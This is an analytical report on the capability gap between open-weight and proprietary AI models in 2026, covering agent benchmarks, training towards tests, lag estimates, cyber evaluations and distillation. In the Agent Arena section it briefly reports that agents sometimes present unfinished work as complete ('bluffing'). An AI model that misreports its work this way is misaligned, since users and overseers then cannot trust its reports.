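Sudo L7 contains 60 tasks in which an agent has to choose a software design, notice hidden risks and recognise when working code still shouldn't be released. Opus 5.5 scored nearly three times as high as the open-weight K3.1 Pro, although the two were level on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Google's proprietary Gemini 4 Argon, however, scored slightly lower than K3.1 Pro. On spreadsheets, GLM-5.3 was only 1.5 points behind Astra.

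Strict grading can magnify a moderate difference in ability. An attempt at the tax test passes only if it earns at least 95% of the points in its rubric. Suppose a rubric has 20 equally weighted criteria. A model that independently meets each one 95% of the time would pass 74% of attempts, while a model that meets each one 85% of the time would pass 18%. A 10-point difference per criterion thus becomes a 56-point difference in the final score. The gap can still matter, because a tax return with several errors may be useless. However, Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits commercially when a test shows that models still have much to learn.

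### Agent Arena

Arena, a company that lets the public use many models through one website, scores agents on the tasks its users give them. It picks a model at random for each session, so no model systematically gets easier requests. In one week, Arena recorded about 160,000 tasks, most often writing code, looking up information and planning.

For each of several signals, the leaderboard estimates

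effect of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across all models

The headline score, called net improvement, is the average of these effects. In November 2026, K3.1 Pro scored +5.1%, from more than 17,500 sessions. That put it first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜* (2026) also gives several of K3's scores:

| Signal | What raises the score | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
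|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user marks the task as a success | +3.8% | +3.9% |
| Praise vs complaint | Praise outnumbers complaints | +1.3% | +7.7% |
| Steerability | The user rarely has to correct the agent, and corrections work | — | +6.5% |
| Bash reliability | Few commands fail through the agent's own mistakes | −4.5% | +7.9% |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | — | — |
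| Net improvement | | +0.9% | +5.1% |

The four published K3.1 Pro scores average 6.5%. If the headline score is still a plain average of five signals, K3.1 Pro's score for tool hallucination must be slightly below zero. Users complained less about K3.1 Pro than about K3, but they were hardly more likely to mark its work as successful. This confirmed success signal is the most direct evidence that users got what they wanted, and three other open-weight models scored higher on it.

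These signals measure users' reactions better than they measure correctness. Arena found that agents occasionally present unfinished work as complete, which it calls "bluffing", and a user who doesn't notice may approve the result.

A rank on this leaderboard is meaningful only for its date. In June, GLM-5.2 ranked tenth and was the top open-weight model, according to an Arena post that Backlist (2026) records. Arena added more than 40 models, many of them proprietary, between that ranking and K3.1 Pro's thirteenth place, so the lower rank doesn't show that open-weight models fell behind. Each strong new model also raises the average that the leaderboard compares other models against.

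Arena also changed its scoring. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the old bash signal measured how long an agent took to recover from an error, so an agent that made no errors got no credit. On 12 October, Arena began counting failures per command instead. It had made a similar change to steerability on 30 September, and it updated the method again on 18 November, after K3.1 Pro received its rank.

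### KellyBench

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work where conditions change and they have to learn from their results, which few agent benchmarks cover. It simulates the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees bookmakers' odds, builds or revises a statistical model, and places bets. It then receives the results and new player statistics. Most models made between 500 and 1,000 tool calls over a season.

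The reward for each matchday is

r = log(money after the matchday / money before it)

Over a season, these rewards add up to the logarithm of final money divided by starting money. No judge model is involved. The agent maximises this reward in the long run by staking a fraction of its money equal to

(*bp* − (1 − *p*)) / *b*

where *p* is the chance of winning and *b* is the profit per pound staked. This is the Kelly criterion, which gives the benchmark its name. Suppose a bet pays a profit of £1.50 per pound and the agent believes it has a 50% chance of winning. The formula tells it to stake a sixth of its money. If the true chance is 40%, the odds are merely fair, but staking a sixth each time shrinks a typical bankroll by 2% per bet, or 91% over 120 bets. A small but persistent error in the agent's estimates can therefore ruin it.

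Every model in the original April 2026 study lost money on average over five runs. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and only three of 25 runs ended in profit. The open-weight GLM-5.2 lost about 30% on average in June. Agents have to bet on every matchday but can bet very small amounts, so both models would have kept more money by doing that.

The 22-point difference is weak evidence of a gap between open-weight and proprietary models because results vary greatly between runs. Several models in the April study lost everything in some runs. To reduce the role of luck, Grady and colleagues also had people with experience at betting funds write a 52-point rubric for strategy quality. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with only 26.5% of the points. Neither giving it research papers on sports prediction nor running it in Claude Code made it profitable.

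### Training towards the benchmarks

Within hours of K3's launch, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate the model's reliability in real work. A stronger doubt is that developers train on tasks that closely resemble public benchmarks, so scores rise faster than usefulness.

Some training tasks resemble the tests. WebExplorer's question generator used three BrowseComp questions as examples, and the GLM-5 Team generated thousands of command-line tasks, the kind of work Terminal-Bench tests. Practising on similar tasks differs from training on the test's own answers and can teach a real skill, but the resemblance is a serious concern if the gains don't carry over to other work.

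Two sudden improvements may look suspicious. *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道* (吕, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro's DeepSWE score rose from 12.8 in the preview version to 62.7 in the final version of August 2026. Moonshot AI's models went from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in 99 days, but only from 12.2% to 16.7% on Surge AI's sudo L7.

In ordinary users' sessions on Agent Arena, Moonshot AI's K3.1 Pro scored 12 points higher than K3 on bash reliability, so its command-line skill improved outside Terminal-Bench too. The gain on Sudo L7 was smaller, possibly because that test measures judgment more than command-line skill. On Surge AI's finance test, the score rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. Moonshot AI may still have trained with Terminal-Bench in mind, but at least part of the gain is real.

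Tests with private tasks are harder to prepare for. AA-Briefcase uses a fully private set of office tasks involving thousands of files. Artificial Analysis tested K3 on it in July 2026, five days after the model's launch. K3 came second with an Elo rating of 1543, behind Fable 5 (1574) and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1501). It met 51% of the rubric criteria, compared with 56% for Fable 5 and 42% for Sol, but its presentation was weaker than Sol's. The result suggests that K3's scores on public tests did not come mainly from practice on them.

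Results on private code are less favourable. For *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs licensed code from real businesses and gave agents brief instructions like those an engineer would receive. One task is to make a billing system charge each business the right tax and exempt certain customers. Each model made eight attempts at each of ten tasks, usually in its developer's own harness. The table compares the September results with scores on the public DeepSWE, taken from developers' announcements and the official leaderboard.

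| Model | DeepSWE v1.1 | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4 | 38.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7 | 31.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 66.9 | 28.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4 | 23.8 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 67.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.0 | 16.2 |

Every model scored far lower on Real-SWE's private code than on DeepSWE. The two open-weight models trailed the average of the other five by 5.5 points on DeepSWE and 5.0 on Real-SWE, but relative to the scores, the gap roughly doubled, from 8% to 17%. With only ten tasks, a task that a model always solves adds 10 points to its score, so neither figure is precise.

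Defenders of open-weight models reply that proprietary developers prepare for public tests just as much, and the table is consistent with that. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 has the highest DeepSWE score but did worse than GLM-5.3 on private code, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped the most. Marie's examples of harness tuning and selective comparison also come from announcements by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This doesn't prove that those companies trained on tasks like DeepSWE's, since Real-SWE is harder and its instructions depend more on each company's own rules. But if both sides do train for public tests, both sides' scores on those tests are too high, and the real gap could be larger or smaller than it appears.

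## How many months open-weight models trail, and why

Scores on different tests have no common unit, so people often express the gap in months. The usual method takes the best open-weight model's score on one index and finds when a proprietary model first reached it:

time lag = today's date − first date on which a public proprietary model scored at least as high

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this rule to Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September. Three different lags follow from that one date:

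| Event | Date (2026) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI offers K3.1 Pro through its API | about 23 October | about 52 days |
| Moonshot AI releases the weights | 4 November | 64 days |
| Raschka makes his comparison | 3 December | 93 days |

The first figure suits a customer who only wants to use the model, and the second suits someone who needs to run or train it. The third describes the state of the competition in December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops, so figures taken on release days are the lowest. If a model comes out 64 days behind and its successor follows 100 days later, the average lag in between is 114 days.

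### One score gap, several lags

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, and averages it over every day in a period. Epoch's widely quoted estimate of four months covers 1 January to 28 May 2026, before the releases of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro. The average score gap in that period was 8 points.

The number of months that the 8-point gap represents depends on when Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up. Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the model as level if it beats the proprietary one in at least 5% of them. Some models therefore count as level although they are probably a little weaker. If Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag would be six months. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5,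 which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Part of this spread arises because frontier scores rise in jumps. On 23 April 2026, Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points and GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4. K2.6 had passed GPT-5, from August 2025, but not Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 153.5 points on 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, K2.6 was at least 156 days behind. A smooth line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 would put it about seven months behind.

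The conversion also depends on how fast proprietary models are improving. A gap of 8 points equals eight months if their best score rises by one point a month, but only four if it rises by two. The lag in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), OpenAI's rate of improvement on Epoch's index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi noted that the lag was fewer months than before but that "the months are denser now". He put K3 at least four months behind, with six as his median guess.

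### US government evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a shorter lag of about six months. It found GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025.

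CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. This lets it compare models evaluated on partly different tests. A gain of 400 points on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 20% chance of success to 71%.

Some of CAISI's tests are private, which seems to affect the estimated lag considerably. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, so this would mean a lag of two months or less. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of translating programs into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February. That makes the lag more than four months, at least double the estimate from public tests for the same model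 and roughly the same skill.

### SemiAnalysis's three eras

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that no single set of tests suits every period. They divide the history of language models into three eras, with four main benchmarks for each. They scale the scores on each benchmark so that the era's best result is 100, then average them. They then measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first leading proprietary model.

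| Era | Proprietary model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |
| Agentic, with another starting model | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months |

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. The first catch-up time counts from GPT-3.5 Turbo's API launch in March 2023. Three eras are very few for such a rule, and the result depends on where each era starts. With GPT-5.2 as the starting model, the catch-up time fell by less than a third from the second era to the last.

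The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which analyzed results on unusual machine-learning problems, found that open-weight models had still not matched OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months. Cloutier and colleagues consider that gap closed after 8.5 months.

Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 a week before GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Open-weight developers can therefore match a given model sooner and still be several releases behind.

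Estimates of K3's lag vary widely by method. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's composite, so by that measure it did not trail that model. Yet Cloutier and colleagues preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They credit Anthropic's surrounding products, such as Claude Code, and note that developers can build training environments that closely resemble public benchmarks. Moonshot AI itself wrote that K3's overall performance trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Raschka's index put K3 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 95 days earlier, on 23 April.

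Moonshot AI's own ranking and Raschka's agree, and SemiAnalysis's staff reached a similar judgment from using the models. So the four-benchmark composite is probably the outlier, and K3 was a few months behind.

### Cyber skills and long tasks

Governments closely follow how far open-weight models lag on cyber tasks because the lag gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can use the same skills without safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, puts the lag at four to seven months. The institute measured a lag of six to ten months in 2025.

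The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks. In one 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI is less confident in the network result because it used only a few networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so both figures may slightly overstate the gap.

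These figures compare GLM-5.2 with proprietary models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps. K3 had not done so by July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of the same network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 never reached the most serious outcome in 41 exploit-development tasks, while the strongest US models reached it in about 20. The two agencies tested the US models with their system-level safeguards off, so the public versions would help an attacker less than these results suggest.

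A later estimate supports this. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index and found that GLM-5.3 matched the proprietary frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to 16 October 2026. It also lists a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, in which open-weight models trailed by about seven months.

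Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind, measured by the length of tasks that agents can finish. It uses data from METR, which estimates how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Even so, the report's figure is close to Epoch's and longer than Raschka's.

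| Estimate | Data from | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | general | best on each day | 4 (6 by the strict rule) |
| CAISI | April 2026 | general | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | general | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | cyber | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
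| Mozilla | up to September 2026 | length of tasks | fitted trend | 4.4 |
| Barry | October 2026 | cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | general | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |

Raschka's figures are the lowest in the table and the only ones that cover K3.1 Pro. The other estimates might also be lower if they included it.

### Proprietary models that the public cannot use

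The estimates use a proprietary model's release date, although its developer may have had the model for months by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They also calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5. Raschka and Epoch both warn that their methods also miss any stronger models that developers never release.

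Estimates based on release dates understate how far open-weight developers are behind what the leading companies have internally. For a model that matches Fable 5, counting from the assumed end of Fable 5's training would add almost four months to the lag. But open-weight developers also test their models before release, so only the difference between the two groups' delays should count, and nobody has published comparable dates for Chinese developers. For someone choosing a model to use, unreleased models are irrelevant.

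Delays before release don't explain why catch-up times have shortened. If the two examples are typical, proprietary developers now release models sooner after training than they did with GPT-4, so catch-up times measured from the end of training would also have fallen.

### Amazon Ergo and the American open-weight models

K3.1 Pro and most of the other models in these comparisons are Chinese. The leading US open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon Ergo, whose weights came out on 1 December. It scored 323 on the Progress Index, a level that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. On 3 December, Ergo trailed by 177 days, compared with 93 days for K3.1 Pro.

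Raschka describes the Chinese and US open-weight leaders as about three months apart. That figure is the 84 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so it measures the gap in proprietary progress, not how long ago a Chinese open-weight model first reached Ergo's score. K3 had only matched the proprietary models of April, so it must have scored lower than Ergo, which matched one from June. K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo. Chinese developers therefore passed Ergo's level between the releases of K3's and K3.1 Pro's weights, 27 to 127 days before Ergo came out.

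### Computing power and the size of the base model

The most common explanation for the gap is that proprietary developers can afford to train larger models for longer. Epoch estimates that training took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations for Kimi K2.5 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative because OpenAI does not publish it.

K2.5 nevertheless came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months after GPT-5's release. By another speculative estimate, xAI's proprietary Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation as K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Computing power alone therefore doesn't determine a model's score. Matching an earlier score with better methods and data can take far less computation than reaching it first. That would let open-weight developers stay close behind with much less hardware, but make it hard for them to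 lead.

Post-training can make up for some of the difference. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, whose base models predicted text about equally well. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On Epoch's own index, the two models are 18 points apart, more than twice the average gap between open-weight and proprietary models in early 2026.

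Moonshot AI's two releases give a more recent measure of the gap. K3 matched the proprietary models of 23 April, and K3.1 Pro, which had the same pre-training but much more post-training, matched those of 1 September, 131 days later. The two sets of weights were released 100 days apart, so the additional post-training was enough to narrow the gap by a month.

That approach may have limits. Thezvi judges that K3's post-training was closer to the frontier than its pre-training, but K3.1 Pro still did far worse than the best proprietary models on scientific command-line tasks. If Yue and colleagues are right that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, open-weight developers will eventually need larger base models and the hardware to train them.

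### Environments, user data and published methods

Reinforcement learning also needs good tasks, and companies with many users can see which tasks people bring and where their models fail. Open-weight developers lose much of this information because people run the models elsewhere. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Developers such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai don't automatically learn anything from that traffic.

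A shortage of user data would fit the results well. K3 did better on public benchmarks than when used in SemiAnalysis's office, and GLM-5.2 did worse on CAISI's private test than on public ones. But no one has measured how much user data contributes, and training towards public benchmarks could produce the same pattern. Developers can also buy environments or build them, as Z.ai did for GLM-5.3 using agents, so a shortage of user data may be easier to overcome than a lack of hardware.

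Published research helps open-weight developers catch up. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and others then work out how to copy it. In September 2024, OpenAI showed what reasoning models could do, and four months later DeepSeek released an open-weight one with a public description of its training. Open-weight developers have since built on one another's work. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, and Solar Open 2 uses Moonshot AI's Kimi Delta Attention.

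Proprietary developers can read the same papers and adopt the best open methods while keeping their own secret, so publication speeds up both sides. Publication is probably a better explanation for the size of the lag (months, not years) than for any recent change in it.

### The dispute over distillation

Developers can also train their models on a proprietary model's answers, a technique called distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba among them. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models.

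Much of what is public about the dispute comes from a Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne republished in November as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). US officials had already raised the matter with Chinese regulators at a meeting in Chengdu in July, warning that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official familiar with the talks, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

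Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation matters. The US official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both the US government and the Chinese developers have an interest in the answer.

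The reporters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. These documents show that the practice is widespread, but they give little evidence of how much it contributed to the abilities of K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3.

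Distillation from Fable 5.1 is unlikely to be the main reason K3.1 Pro matched it, because K3.1 Pro did so only 52 days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1. In that time, Moonshot AI would have had to collect Fable 5.1's answers, train on them, test the result and launch it. Moonshot AI could, however, have trained on answers from older Claude or GPT models earlier.

A model that starts by imitating another can later outperform it, as the small browser agent OpenWebRL-4B did. Distillation from proprietary models could be an equally useful start for a much larger agent. If so, the agent's progress could not be divided cleanly between distillation and later training, because the later training would not have worked as well without distillation.

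The public evidence supports little more than Thezvi's description of K3 as "somewhat distilled." To measure the effect of distillation, a developer would have to train the same base model with and without answers from proprietary models and publish both results.

### Whether the lag will shrink

Straight-line forecasts predict that open-weight models will soon catch up. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the downward trend in the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index to zero. On 3 December, the predicted date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index.

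Dborin himself doubted the forecast. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed at just under five months throughout. He also noted that much of the models' improvement had been in coding. Other long-term comparisons show no steady fall in the lag either. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points, both slightly smaller than its estimates for early 2026. Raschka's release-day figures were 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 95 for K3.

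The best evidence that the lag is shrinking is Mozilla's fit, in which the length of tasks that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for proprietary models. If both rates held, a lag of 4.4 months would disappear in about 11 months, or by the summer of 2027. Mozilla does not assume that the rates will hold, and writes that the gap "resets every release cycle".

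Such rates might not last. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, and he suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted after OpenAI. Open-weight developers may now be getting the same boost, in which case they would gain ground for a while and then return to the ordinary pace.

### Whether the lag will grow

The main evidence for a growing gap comes from OpenAI's base models. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published figures for their pretraining loss in Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

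loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | earlier text)

Here N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, plots the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before. The fit leaves out an internal OpenAI model.

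If open-weight base models continue to improve at roughly the old rate, they will fall further behind, and developers will have to close a larger gap in post-training. But OpenAI's data cover only its own models, so outsiders cannot check whether K3's base model improved as quickly.

The acceleration may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The steep part of the curve would then be a one-time catch-up, and OpenAI would keep a lead that stopped growing once it had applied that research. The steep period covers less than a year, which is too short to tell a lasting change from a single jump.

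A lower loss doesn't translate directly into a more capable agent. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the capability indices show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss data. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those spent on reasoning.

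The lag has not grown since OpenAI's loss began to fall faster. Raschka's release-day figure fell from 95 days in July to 64 in November. Mozilla counted a gap of 5 points on Epoch's index on 1 September, compared with Epoch's average of 8 for January to May. The lag could still grow in 2027, because newer base models may not have been post-trained or released yet.

Faster proprietary progress could also widen the score gap, and with it the difference that users notice, without lengthening the lag.

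The leading companies might also choose to slow down. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and pause at each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan is interested in shared measures but warns that limits on loss have drawbacks. Lorica notes that such limits would push companies to get more from reinforcement learning instead. If open-weight developers did not accept the same limits, their base models could catch up while the proprietary companies paused.
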